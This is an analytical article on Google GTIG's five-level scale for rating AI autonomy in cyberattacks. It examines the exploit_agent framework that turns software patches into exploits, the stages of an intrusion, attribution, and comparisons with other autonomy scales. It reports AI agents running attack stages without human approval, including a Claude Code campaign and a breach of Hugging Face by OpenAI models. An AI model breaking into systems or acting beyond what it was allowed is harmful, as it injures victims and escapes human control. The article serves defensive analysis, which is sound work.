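# Google's Five-Level Scale of AI Autonomy in Cyberattacks

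## Background: who made the scale and what it measures

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, reported that attackers had used AI systems to find software flaws and break in through them without a person directing each step. The report was an issue of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a recurring publication on how attackers use AI. GTIG's analysts believe they have found the first attack that AI ran from end to end, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. They named the system behind it exploit_agent.

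GTIG rates the use of AI in cyberattacks on a five-level scale. The higher the level, the more of an intrusion AI carries out, and at Level 5 it carries out several stages of an attack. Mancini (2026) reported in *Google*, an article for The Hill, that GTIG's analysts think attacks have reached the top level, which the article calls "Stage 5". The scale measures autonomy, not harm, so a Level 5 attack can do less damage than one with a lower rating.

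### GTIG, Mandiant and the Tracker

GTIG works to protect Alphabet (Google's parent company), its users and its customers. It tracks criminal and state-backed threat actors (people or groups that carry out cyberattacks) and covert political influence campaigns.

Mandiant is Google's incident-response unit. When an organisation discovers a break-in, Mandiant's investigators work out how the intruders got in, what they did and what they took. Google says in a post on its customer forum, Google Cloud Community, that Mandiant spends more than 450,000 hours a year on such investigations. Mandiant's consultants also attack clients' systems, by agreement, to find weaknesses before anyone else does. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes such tests on retail chatbots and on AI systems with access to sensitive records.

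Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November, updated GTIG's January 2025 analysis, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*. Google published further issues of the Tracker on 12 February, 11 May, 8 September and 16 November 2026. It calls the Tracker quarterly, though the gaps between these issues range from about ten to seventeen weeks. GTIG and Mandiant also publish separate studies between issues, such as Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which came out on 30 October and gives advice on defending against AI attack frameworks.

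Google said the May issue drew on Mandiant's incident-response work, Gemini, and GTIG's own research. Gemini is Google's family of AI models, and Google can see what attackers ask it to do. GTIG's research includes following English- and Russian-language underground forums where criminals advertise AI tools, as Google described in November 2025. The September issue drew on much the same sources, according to the security news site CyberInsider.

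The inputs are most useful in combination. In the February issue, Google described an actor, labelled UNC6418, who used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw a phishing campaign (deceptive messages meant to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) against all of those accounts. From the prompts alone, GTIG would have learned only that the actor was interested in certain people, and from the messages alone it might not have learned that AI was involved.

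Google did not say who UNC6418 was. Attribution, the judgement about who carried out an attack and with what confidence, is separate from how much of the attack AI performed. GTIG named no group or state behind exploit_agent but could still rate what the system did.

Google has records of what attackers type into Gemini, but not of what they type into models they run on their own machines, some of which exploit_agent used. For those models, GTIG has to infer the AI's part from whatever the attackers left behind. Google also selects the cases, applies the scale and sells protection against the attacks it describes, though none of this makes the findings wrong. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a companion post published on the same day as the November issue, promotes its AI Threat Defense product.

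### The stages of an intrusion

The attack lifecycle is the sequence of stages in an intrusion, from studying the target to stealing data or causing damage. Suppose a regional newspaper runs its website on a popular publishing program, and an intruder wants its subscriber list.

The intruder begins with reconnaissance, finding out which program the site uses, in which version, and who looks after it. To prepare the attack, the intruder needs a vulnerability, a flaw in the software that an outsider can misuse, and an exploit, code or a method that uses the flaw to make the system do what its owner did not permit. Running the exploit against the newspaper's server gives the intruder initial access. To keep that access, the intruder installs a web shell, a small malicious program that accepts commands over the web.

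The subscriber list is probably on another machine, so the intruder explores the newspaper's network, guesses or steals passwords, and moves from the web server to the database, a stage that analysts call lateral movement. Finally the intruder copies the list out or does damage, for instance by encrypting the newspaper's files and demanding a ransom. Throughout, the intruder has to keep a channel open for sending instructions ("command and control") and avoid the newspaper's defences.

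Real attacks skip stages, repeat them or run several at once, but the sequence gives analysts a common way to describe the stage at which attackers used AI. In May Google listed thirteen techniques in which AI had directly helped attackers, and sorted them under headings from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Nine fell under reconnaissance and preparation. The other four concerned getting in, hiding, and command and control.

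The lifecycle also helps in interpreting the phrase "end to end". In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), GTIG senior analyst Kelli Vanderlee described the November finding more narrowly, as the first case GTIG had identified of a threat actor using language models to automate finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to gain access. In the newspaper example, those steps take the intruder as far as the web server, but not yet to the subscriber list.

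### Patches, zero-days and n-days

The newspaper's main protection is the patch, a change that the software's maker publishes to fix a vulnerability. An attacker's task depends heavily on whether a patch exists yet.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed when attackers first use it, so the newspaper has no patch to install. An n-day is a flaw that is publicly known or already fixed but still exploitable on systems that have not been updated. The "n" is the number of days since the flaw became public. If the maker of the publishing program releases a patch on Monday and the newspaper installs it on Friday, the site has an n-day from Monday until Friday.

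A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the program's code before and after the fix and work back to the flaw. Attackers can do this as soon as the patch is released, and the newspaper remains vulnerable until it installs the patch. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, made this point to Information Age and warned that AI could shorten the time organisations have to respond.

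Exploits produced quickly may not work. On 21 October 2026, vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Otto reported that hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, and that most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

When GTIG says that exploit_agent automates "vulnerability discovery", it means that the system works back from a published fix, which shows roughly where to look. An attacker searching for a zero-day has no such clue. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, as saying that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale.

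### Scripts, chatbots, agents and frameworks

Attackers automated their work long before language models existed, so an analyst learns little from the absence of a person at the keyboard. A scale of autonomy has to capture who decides the next step. This is clearest when something goes wrong, for example when the intruder's exploit fails because the newspaper runs a slightly unusual version of the publishing program.

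A fixed script can do a great deal of harm unattended, but it only carries out decisions that a person made in advance. It might try one exploit against ten thousand websites overnight. When the exploit fails at the newspaper's site, the script records an error and goes on to the next address, or tries whatever alternative its programmer included.

An intruder using a chatbot copies an error message into the conversation, asks what went wrong, reads the answer and tries again. The person carries out each step on the model's advice, and this can continue through an entire attack. In November 2025 Google described a suspected China-linked actor who consulted Gemini on reconnaissance, phishing, lateral movement, command and control, and data exfiltration. AI had a part in almost every stage of that campaign, but counting those stages would rate the actor far too high on autonomy, because the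 actor asked the model for help rather than handing the work over to it.

Some malicious programs fall between a script and an agent. The malware PROMPTSTEAL, for example, gets commands from a language model and runs them without checking them, but its code fixes the order of steps.

An AI agent is a language model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using connected tools. The intruder gives it an objective, such as gaining access to the newspaper's server. The model picks an action, the software around it runs the corresponding tool and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. When the exploit fails, the agent can read the error, change the code and try again, or look for another route. In its February issue, Google similarly defined agentic AI as systems that make independent decisions and take many steps "without constant human oversight". By May, Google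 wrote that the model in some operations had gone from being a "passive advisor" to an active participant.

Much of an agent's autonomy depends on the code and tools around the model, which engineers call scaffolding. With different scaffolding, the same model can be a chatbot or an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects scaffolding to become a better guide than techniques to how dangerous an attacker is, because more and more attackers will ask models for the same techniques. An analyst who sees only the requests may therefore miss the scaffolding, which matters most for a rating.

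A multi-agent framework is software that divides a task among several AI agents and coordinates them. In the newspaper case, one agent might study the website, another write the exploit and a third test it, while the framework passes results between them. Some of these frameworks began as tools for penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. In May, Google described a suspected China-linked actor using one of them, Strix, to find and check vulnerabilities while targeting a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The same actor ran another tool, Hexstrike, with a memory system that kept an updated record of the targets, so that an agent could switch between scanning tools based on what it had already found.

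A framework of several agents does not automatically rate higher than a single agent. Several agents that wait for approval before every action depend more on a person than one agent that acts without approval.

A "human in the loop" is a person who must direct or approve a step before an AI system takes it. A person can start an attack and profit from it without being in the loop for any step in between. Someone still has to install the system, pay for or steal access to the models, and set the goal. According to Otto, the exploit_agent files included a note telling the user where to enter access keys for "auto-exploitation". Headlines about attacks with "no human input" blur this distinction, so anyone rating an attack carefully has to state, for each stage, whether the AI could have gone ahead if nobody had been watching.

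Analysts can rarely watch an attacker at work, so they work out that answer from several kinds of evidence. An attacker's exposed server can hold the attack system's code and settings, and sometimes data stolen from victims. Live intrusions leave traces on victims' machines and in network traffic, as in an August 2026 campaign against users of the print-management software PaperCut. AI companies' logs record what attackers asked a model to do, and malware samples can contain the instructions that the malware sends to a model while running.

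## The five levels and how to apply them

To turn such evidence into a rating, an analyst needs definitions of the levels. Mancini's article in The Hill partly defines Level 5 as AI models carrying out "multiple attack lifecycle stages" with at least one human operator involved. A search of the news coverage did not find Google's names, definitions or examples for Levels 1 to 4. Otto's CyberScoop article on the same findings did not mention the scale.

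### The gap below Level 5

The missing definitions are hard to guess correctly. Google's 2026 issues do suggest a progression. The May issue described attackers using AI to augment various phases of an attack. The September issue was titled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, and the November issue opened with attackers moving past "basic prompting" to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. A reader could arrange these descriptions under Levels 1 to 4, but Google may have drawn the lines quite differently. Level 1 might cover a single question to a chatbot, or attacks that use no AI. Level 4 might differ from Level 5 in the number of stages, the amount of supervision, or whether anyone had seen the system used against a real victim.

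An analyst who has only the wording for Level 5, the top level, can judge whether a case meets it. If the case does not, the only safe rating is "below Level 5".

Google's September findings suggest what attacks just below the top level look like. Gizmodo reported that attackers were already using AI at multiple stages of an attack. According to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, their agents could scan infrastructure, troubleshoot failures and harvest credentials with limited human intervention, but Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack outside the laboratory. Ten weeks later, GTIG's analysts announced that attacks had reached the top level.

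Attackers had therefore already used AI at several stages before November, and the new element was the absence of a person directing the work. If Level 5 was new in November, it must differ from the level below in more than the number of stages at which attackers use AI. But GTIG might have given some of the September activity the same rating, in which case this conclusion would not follow.

### The human operator at Level 5

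Mancini's account of Level 5 includes a human operator, but the same article quotes a Google statement that attackers' AI frameworks scan software updates, work out which flaw a patch fixed and build an attack for it, "all without human involvement". Other accounts also vary on how much humans are involved. Matthews wrote of attacks with "little or no human intervention". Kahan (2026), in a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, described systems that break into organisations almost without human intervention and, one paragraph later, a complete attack cycle without any human involvement.

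Some of the disagreement may come from paraphrase. Mancini's sentence quotes only the words "multiple attack lifecycle stages". The clause about the operator is Mancini's own phrasing, so Google's original condition may be stricter or looser. Google's statement covers only three tasks, all of which come before the break-in. Otto's opening sentence makes the broadest claim, that there is no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion", but the line he quotes from Google's report covers only the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

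The two accounts are compatible if they refer to different stages of an attack, since a person can set up and start an attack without being in the loop while it runs. Taken literally, "without human involvement" would be false of almost any attack that somebody launched on purpose, even if the attack then ran "without a human in the loop".

"At least one human operator" has several possible meanings, and they lead to different ratings. It may mean that somebody is behind the attack. That would exclude incidents in which an AI system breaks into a computer with no attacker directing it, such as the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI models, which Mancini's article also covers. This limit would suit a unit whose job is to track people and groups. The phrase may also mean that one operator is enough for work that once took a team. Both meanings are consistent with an attack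 in which nobody approves a step. If instead the operator has to direct the AI as it works, Level 5 would require the human direction that Google says was missing in November.

*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses a campaign in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did 80 to 90% of the attackers' work. People chose the targets, reviewed what the agent found and approved further actions, a role the analysis calls supervisor rather than operator. By Mancini's wording this would be Level 5, since AI carried out several stages and human operators were involved. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, more than a year before GTIG announced that attacks had reached the top of its scale. Either attackers had reached Level 5 long before the announcement, or Google's full definition contains a condition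 about approval that Mancini's paraphrase leaves out. The second explanation fits better with Google's emphasis on the missing human in the loop, but this is an inference.

Even a condition about approval would leave some cases hard to classify. Suppose the intruder who wants the newspaper's subscriber list gets a phone message after each step the agent completes, and can stop the agent at any time. Writers on autonomous weapons call this being "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The intruder is watching but not approving anything, since the agent would carry on if the phone were switched off.

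Now suppose the agent must ask before each step, and the intruder presses "yes" every time without reading. The intruder is formally in the loop, but in practice the AI makes every decision. An investigator with the agent's records might notice that each approval arrived within a second or two, but an investigator with only the traces on the newspaper's server could not tell this attack from one with no approvals.

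### Two quantities in one number

The single scale from 1 to 5 combines breadth (the number of stages at which AI does the work) with independence (how little a person decides within each stage), though the two can vary separately. DFRLab, the digital forensics lab of the Atlantic Council think tank, treated them separately before GTIG's scale appeared. Its *Hacking with AI* (2024) recommended tests of AI models that cover different attack phases, actors and levels of autonomy.

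The newspaper intrusion shows what happens when one number represents both. It has five stages: reconnaissance, preparing the exploit, initial access, lateral movement and data theft. We can imagine three ways of carrying it out.

In the assisted intrusion, a person uses a chatbot at every stage. The chatbot suggests how to identify the publishing program, explains the flaw, drafts the exploit, interprets error messages from the newspaper's network and recommends how to compress the stolen list. The person decides what to do with each answer and runs every command.

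In the unattended intrusion, a person picks the newspaper, finds out which software it runs and gives an agent the web address at midnight. While the person sleeps, the agent studies the latest patch, writes an exploit, tries it, reads the error, rewrites the code, gets in at about three in the morning and then stops. Later that morning, the person explores the network by hand, finds the database and copies the list.

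In the supervised intrusion, an agent carries out all five stages. Before each stage, it presents a plan and waits for a person to approve it.

A reader can compare the stages by giving each one 0 points if the person works without AI, 1 if AI advises, 2 if AI acts but needs approval, and 3 if AI acts unattended. This scoring is only an illustration and is unrelated to Google's method.

| Way of counting | Assisted | Unattended | Supervised |
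|---|---|---|---|
| Stages at which AI has any part | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Stages that AI carries out | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Stages that AI carries out without approval | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total points | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The ranking of the three break-ins depends on the method. The unattended intrusion ranks last when we count every stage involving AI, but first when we count only the stages where AI acts without approval. By point totals, it ranks just above the assisted intrusion, though different point values could reverse that order. All three methods are reasonable because each measures something different.

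Under the Level 5 wording, the assisted intrusion should not qualify, because a person carries out every stage, even though AI helps with each one. But if the chatbot writes the whole exploit and the person merely saves the file, an analyst could argue that AI carried out the preparation stage. Two such stages would count as "multiple". The published wording does not specify how much of a stage the AI must do to count as having carried it out. There is also no way to tell which of the lower levels the assisted intrusion belongs to.

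The unattended intrusion fits the Level 5 wording better, even though a person does three of the five stages by hand. Two stages are "multiple" in the ordinary sense, there is one operator, and nobody approves a step while the agent works. The two unattended stages also roughly match what GTIG's Kelli Vanderlee described to Information Age in the November case, from finding the vulnerability to gaining access. If that was enough for exploit_agent, it should be enough here. But "end to end" would describe this attack poorly, because its owner still had most of the newspaper's network to search.

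The supervised intrusion fully fits Mancini's wording but doesn't meet Google's requirement that no human be in the loop. Its rating depends on whether that requirement is applied, as does the rating of the similar campaign that IAPS described.

If the unattended intrusion is Level 5, the top level covers both an agent that only breaks in and one that completes all five stages overnight and has the subscriber list ready by morning. A Level 5 rating is therefore much more informative when the analyst adds which stages the AI carried out.

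The number of stages also depends on how the analyst divides the attack. Finding the flaw, writing the exploit and running it could be three stages, though the division above counts them as two. An analyst who grouped them all as "getting in" would count one, and the unattended intrusion would no longer involve "multiple" stages, even though the agent had done the same things. A shared catalogue such as MITRE ATT&CK reduces this problem but offers little help with judging independence because, as Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) found in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, it has no identifiers for autonomous orchestration.

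### Driving automation and other scales

The best-known scale of this kind comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its standard J3016, first issued in 2014, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1: Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
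| 2: Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road |
| 3: Conditional automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4: High automation | Does all the driving under set conditions and copes with its own failures | Need not take over |
| 5: Full automation | Does the same wherever a person could drive | Need not take over |

SAE's scale also combines more than one quantity in a single number. From Level 1 to Level 2, the system takes on more of the work. From Level 2 to Level 3, it takes over watching the road, and from Level 3 to Level 4, it becomes responsible for handling failures. The last step removes the limits on where and when it can drive. This mixture causes less trouble than it might because SAE states which question decides each boundary, so two engineers who disagree about a car's level know which question to answer.

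J3016 also addresses the problem of the human operator by excluding choosing the destination and scheduling the trip from the driving task. A passenger who tells a driverless car to go to the airport does not lower its level. Under the same rule for intrusions, a person could choose the newspaper as the target and start the agent without lowering the rating. This is the most natural way to reconcile Google's two statements, though Google may not have had SAE's rule in mind.

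SAE's treatment of failure also applies well to cyberattacks. A person has to be ready to take over at SAE Level 3, but not at Level 4. For an intrusion, the equivalent question is who responds when an exploit fails. An agent that then stops and waits for its owner depends on a person, even if it never asks for permission.

The comparison becomes misleading at Level 5. SAE's Level 5 requires a car to handle every road and condition that a human driver could, so a driverless taxi that works only in one city is Level 4, however well it drives. GTIG's Level 5, as Mancini gives it, requires only multiple stages. An agent that can break into websites running unpatched software but do nothing once inside is more like the taxi. Readers who know the SAE scale may therefore take "Level 5" to mean that AI can conduct any attack against any target, which is far more than GTIG's wording supports.

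The evidence also differs, because a carmaker designs a driving system for a particular level and can tell regulators which one, while attackers don't publish that information.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes another approach, defining five levels for agents in general by the user's role. At the first and lowest level, the user is an operator, who directs the work while the agent helps. At the second, the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent. At the third, the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice. At the fourth, the user is an approver, whose consent the agent seeks only for certain steps. At the fifth, the user is an observer, who can watch and stop the agent but does not take part. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capabilities.

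On this scale, the newspaper's intruder is an operator throughout the assisted intrusion and an approver throughout the supervised one. In the unattended intrusion, the intruder is an observer for two stages, while asleep, and has no agent to work with for the other three. The role has to be stated for each stage, which keeps independence separate from breadth. The terms can also easily mislead. Feng and colleagues use "operator" for the user who leaves least to the AI, while Mancini uses it for a person involved in attacks at the top of GTIG's scale.

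Security researchers have proposed scales of their own. *CAI* (2025), a paper by researchers at the Spanish company Alias Robotics and two Austrian universities, presented what it called the first classification of autonomy levels in cybersecurity. It predicted that by 2028 most cybersecurity actions would be autonomous, "with humans teleoperating", which means people would still control the machines from a distance.

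No single scale has become standard. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, estimated that most organisations using AI agents have no formal way of classifying the agents' autonomy. The estimate is rough because it rests on conversations with practitioners and various industry surveys, but it suggests that a security manager who reads about a "Level 5" attack will often have no scale to compare it with, or will compare it with the wrong one.

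### What a rating leaves out

An autonomy rating does not measure skill. Google warned, as Matthews reported, that autonomous systems could open attacks to criminals with limited technical expertise. A highly autonomous attack can therefore have an unskilled operator, because the software supplies the expertise. Skill has its own scales. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels*, for instance, loosely defines three levels of agentic skill, starting from models about as capable as GPT-4. A model could rank high on that scale and still act only when a person told it to.

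A more autonomous attack can even be easier to detect. The tools in the November issue give up stealth for speed, according to Otto, and leave conspicuous traces on the systems they attack. A patient human intruder who uses no AI would presumably rate at or near the bottom for autonomy, but might stay in the newspaper's network for months before anyone noticed.

The scale also doesn't measure success. An agent that tries a thousand websites on its own initiative and gets into none of them has still acted autonomously. SAE's levels likewise describe what a system is designed to do, not how safely it drives. Matthews noted that Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into with exploit_agent.

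Some in the security industry doubt that autonomy is the right thing to measure. In *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack*, DeBolt (2026) argued that security leaders should ask where AI gives attackers enough leverage to change the cost, speed or scale of an intrusion. The article is sponsored content, and DeBolt is president of Intel 471, which sells threat intelligence, but the argument is still reasonable. If the exploit would have arrived two hours after the patch either way, the newspaper's staff gain little from knowing that nobody approved it.

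Autonomy does affect scale, however, because a person's attention is limited. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times during an intrusion and each request takes its owner two minutes. That is 100 minutes for each victim, so one person can finish four intrusions in an eight-hour day, and 500 would take more than a hundred working days. Without the requests, the limits are computing power, access to models and the supply of vulnerable websites. Going from a few approvals to none can increase the number of victims more than any improvement in the agent's skill. DeBolt's measures would show whether that had happened, but an autonomy rating cannot.

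### Rating attacks, not the world

GTIG's definition refers to AI carrying out "multiple attack lifecycle stages", which can describe an attack but not the world in general. Mancini wrote that, according to Google's analysts, "the threat level has reached Stage 5". That wording suggests a government's terrorism alert level, where one number describes the danger to a whole country at a given time.

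The scale rates individual attacks, much as hurricane categories rate individual storms. A Category 5 storm has winds above a certain speed, but most storms in the same season are weaker. Likewise, one Level 5 attack is enough to make 5 the highest level that GTIG has seen, but it does not show how common such attacks are. To estimate that, an analyst would need ratings for a representative set of intrusions, including the many in which attackers used AI only for advice or not at all.

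Unlike an alert level, a record of the highest level observed can never go down. It would stay at 5 even if every exploit_agent server went offline and no attacker built another.

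## Evidence from an attacker's exposed server

GTIG found exploit_agent on a staging server, a machine on which attackers keep tools and stolen files between operations. The owner had left the server exposed to the internet. It also held data taken from victims and scripts for the later stages of an intrusion, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

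Neither Riley nor Otto explained how GTIG found the server. Researchers often find such machines by scanning the internet for servers that show their files to anyone who connects, or by following up an address from an attack they are already investigating. An address taken from a victim's records would link the server to a break-in for which there is also evidence from the victim's side. If GTIG found the server by scanning, the server's contents may be the only evidence of what the system did.

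Reporters also differ on whether exploit_agent was working at the time. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, wrote that GTIG found it running. Leclerc (2026), in *Un seuil important a été dépassé*, wrote that it lay dormant ("dormait"), under a headline about an AI that hackers had abandoned. Both were summarising Google's findings, and either may have chosen the verb for effect. But the difference matters because analysts can watch a running system choose a flaw and attack a site, whereas they can only read the files of a dormant one.

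Even files are better evidence of AI's role than investigators usually get. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced a zero-day exploit that GTIG believed an attacker had developed with AI. GTIG inferred this from the finished exploit. On the staging server, it had the software that directs the models, so it did not have to infer that AI was involved.

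### From a published patch to an attempted break-in

The user first enters access keys for AI models in the system's configuration file. The system can use several models at once, including frontier models (the most capable ones) from outside companies and models that run on the attackers' own machines. When a popular web application receives a patch, the system compares the code before and after the change. The models use the difference to identify the flaw in the old version and draft an exploit, which the system then runs. Information Age reported that the system can do this without asking for approval or waiting for further instructions.

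Google published an excerpt that shows exploit_agent at the comparison stage, studying Spectra, an extension for the website program WordPress. Faisal wrote that the system was examining Spectra's access controls, the rules that determine which users may do what. If an update to such rules adds a check that a visitor is an administrator before they can change a page, anyone who compares the two versions can see that the older one lacked the check.

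Riley reported that GTIG thinks attackers may find this kind of work more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because a model working on a patched flaw has to read only the changes, not the entire program.

The excerpt does not establish that exploit_agent found a usable flaw in Spectra or attacked any site running the extension. Some AI-generated exploits fail, as Google acknowledged in Matthews's article. Riley and Otto both wrote that exploit_agent runs its exploits, but neither said what it runs them against. Attackers, like legitimate security researchers, often test an exploit on their own copy of a program, and a system that did only this would still "execute" exploits automatically.

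The victim records are the best evidence that it attacked real websites. Telemetry on the server (data that software collects about the systems it deals with) suggested to GTIG that the operator was most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Google did not name the sites. The operator may have targeted them deliberately, or may have started from a list of websites that happened to be largely French. Either way, a person probably chose the targets, though this is not clear from the public accounts.

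### The later stages

GTIG also found scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing web shells. One script erased web shells that rival attackers had left behind. This is useful to attackers who exploit n-days, because they can all read the same patch and several may break into the same unpatched website in the same week. An attacker who removes the others' web shells can keep the site to themselves.

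The scripts show what the operator was equipped to do after a break-in, but not who or what ran them. There are at least three possibilities. The agents may have had the scripts as tools and decided when to use each one. The framework may have run the same script after every successful exploit, in which case no person was involved and no model made a decision. Or the operator may have reviewed the results and run the scripts by hand on the sites that seemed worth pursuing.

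Investigators with access to the whole server could probably tell whether the agents or a person used the scripts. The framework's settings might list the scripts among the tools its agents can call, while a history of typed commands with misspellings and long pauses would suggest a person. Information Age described the scripts only as capable of further activity on compromised systems, and neither Riley nor Otto connected them to the agents, so the later stages cannot yet support a claim about AI autonomy.

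The stolen data raises the same problem. It shows that someone broke in, but the operator could have got it with an exploit that the agents wrote, a guessed password, or an older attack that involved no AI. To show that exploit_agent was responsible, an investigator would want to match the time the system ran an exploit against a site with the time of the intrusion in that site's own records and the time the stolen files reached the staging server.

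| Stage | What GTIG found | Who or what did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Telemetry on French media, entertainment and education sites | Probably a person |
| Finding the flaw | Software that compares code before and after a patch, and an excerpt of it at work | AI |
| Writing the exploit | Software that drafts exploits | AI |
| Running the exploit | Software that executes exploits automatically | The AI system, by design |
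| Keeping access | Scripts that install web shells and erase those of rivals | Unknown |
| Exploring the network and guessing passwords | Scripts | Unknown |
| Taking data | Data from victims | Unknown |

### How many break-ins succeeded

Matthews pointed out that Google gave no figure for successful attacks, and wrote that exploit_agent could "attempt" to exploit weaknesses. The computer scientist Craig Costello told Information Age that Google had found an AI system "set up" to turn a published fix into an "attempted break-in", with no person steering each step. The published evidence fully supports Costello's careful description, which covers what the system was designed to do and leaves open whether any break-in succeeded.

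Kelli Vanderlee went further. She co-wrote Google's November issue with three other named authors, so she presumably knows much more about the server than Costello does. She described the last automated step as exploitation "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". The plural suggests at least two victims, but the phrase could describe the purpose of the exploitation rather than its result.

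A change in GTIG's findings also suggests that it believes the system reached real victims. GTIG had seen no fully autonomous attack outside the laboratory as of September, but in November Riley reported that this had changed. GTIG's analysts had distinguished between laboratory and real-world attacks only two months earlier, so they are unlikely to have forgotten the distinction. They may well have logs that show exploit_agent going from a patch to a compromised website without human intervention.

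The press accounts do not describe a log of a complete unattended run. Such a log would contain, in order, the update, the model's note of a likely flaw, the exploit, its launch by the system, and the target's response, with no human messages in between. By publishing one with the victim's name removed, Google could resolve most of the doubts about this case, including whether the operator had to step in when an exploit failed.

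The companies behind the frontier models might be able to supply part of this record. A company that issues an access key can normally look up when the key's account was active and perhaps what requests it sent. Neither Riley nor Otto identified the companies or mentioned whether GTIG had asked them. Models on the attackers' own machines leave no such records with anyone else, so this record would have a gap if an operator used them for the most incriminating steps.

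### "Discovery and exploitation" and "end to end"

Google claims that attackers fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Otto's opening sentence went beyond that claim, and so did other accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* opens with the claim that an AI tool "carried out the first-ever fully automated cyberattack". Leclerc's summary describes an AI hacking French sites without any human involvement.

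These claims go further than Google's. Discovery and exploitation get an intruder into a network. An end-to-end attack would also include keeping access, exploring the network and taking something, and for those stages GTIG found only scripts and stolen files. The server contains material from nearly the whole attack lifecycle, as we would also expect if an operator had automated the first half and done the rest by hand. A reporter could easily have taken that material as evidence that the AI handled every stage.

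The word "exploitation" may have added to the confusion. To a security analyst, it means using a flaw to get past a program's defences, which can take less than a second. A general reader may think it means exploiting the victim, which would include everything the attacker does afterwards.

The headline of Arghire (2026), *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, stays closer to the finding. Weaponising a flaw means turning it into a working exploit, and the evidence of autonomy is strongest for this step. "In real attacks" fits GTIG's judgement that somebody had deployed the system against real targets, and does not describe what happened inside the victims' networks.

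The narrower reading makes the attack less autonomous, but not much less dangerous. An operator with a web shell on a newspaper's site can come back at any time, sell the access or run a script that copies the subscriber list. If exploit_agent could reliably get that far on its own, the remaining work might be routine.

### Why "Russian-speaking" and not "Russian"

GTIG based its attribution on Russian-language code comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. One comment in the configuration file is an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". Information Age reported GTIG's conclusion that a Russian speaker may have developed exploit_agent, operated it, or both.

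That "or" matters because the person who writes a tool is often not the person who uses it. Criminals sell and share software, and an attacker anywhere could run a Russian speaker's program without translating the comments. The comment about the keys is an instruction, which suggests that its author had some other user in mind. It may have come from an AI coding assistant, since these often warn people not to paste secret keys into a conversation and normally answer in the language of the request. This is speculation, but if it is right, the comment shows which language somebody used with the assistant.

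Comments in Russian are weak evidence that an attacker was in Russia, whoever wrote them. Well over 200 million people speak Russian, and many of them live in other countries, including Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Israel and Germany. Comments are also easy to fake. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues that pointed to North Korean hackers, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A language model can now write fluent comments in any language, so planting false clues takes almost no effort. However, an attacker who planted them is unlikely to have relied on an exposed server to reveal them, and the simplest explanation is still that a Russian speaker was involved.

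To name a group, analysts look for evidence that is harder to fake or share, such as a server address that appeared in an earlier campaign, scripts that reuse unusual code from a known group's malware, or a login from an account that investigators can trace. To name a state, they also need signs that the operator worked for it or at its direction. Otto reported that the researchers did not name a group or a state.

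The other finds do not show whether the attacker was a criminal or worked for a state. The focus on French media could suggest Russian state interest, but the entertainment and education targets fit that theory less well, and criminals attack poorly maintained websites of every kind. The script that erases rivals' web shells suggests competition for hacked sites, which is common among criminals, though a spy would also prefer to be alone on a server. The system's sophistication does not indicate a government either. Costello told Information Age that states keep an "edge" in long, complex operations against chosen targets, but that AI lowers the cost of work that smaller criminal groups might once have needed a specialist to do.

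Some news coverage made claims about Russia that Google had not made. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), a short item in the Russian newspaper relaying the American outlet's story, kept "Russian-speaking" in its headline. PRO TV Chișinău's *Primul atac cibernetic realizat complet automatizat cu ajutorul AI, raportat de Google* (2026), a Moldovan broadcaster's article on the same story, also described Russian-speaking hackers in its text, but its full headline added that suspicions pointed towards Russia. The next day, Stevenson's *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack* (2026) called the software itself Russian in its headline, above a picture labelled "Google, Putin".

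### The level and how sure it is

The Level 5 rating is very probably based on exploit_agent, because the Google statement in Mancini's article, about frameworks that turn software updates into attacks, describes exactly what exploit_agent does. However, Mancini reported that the threat in general had reached Level 5, and the accounts from Riley, Otto and Information Age don't give exploit_agent its own level.

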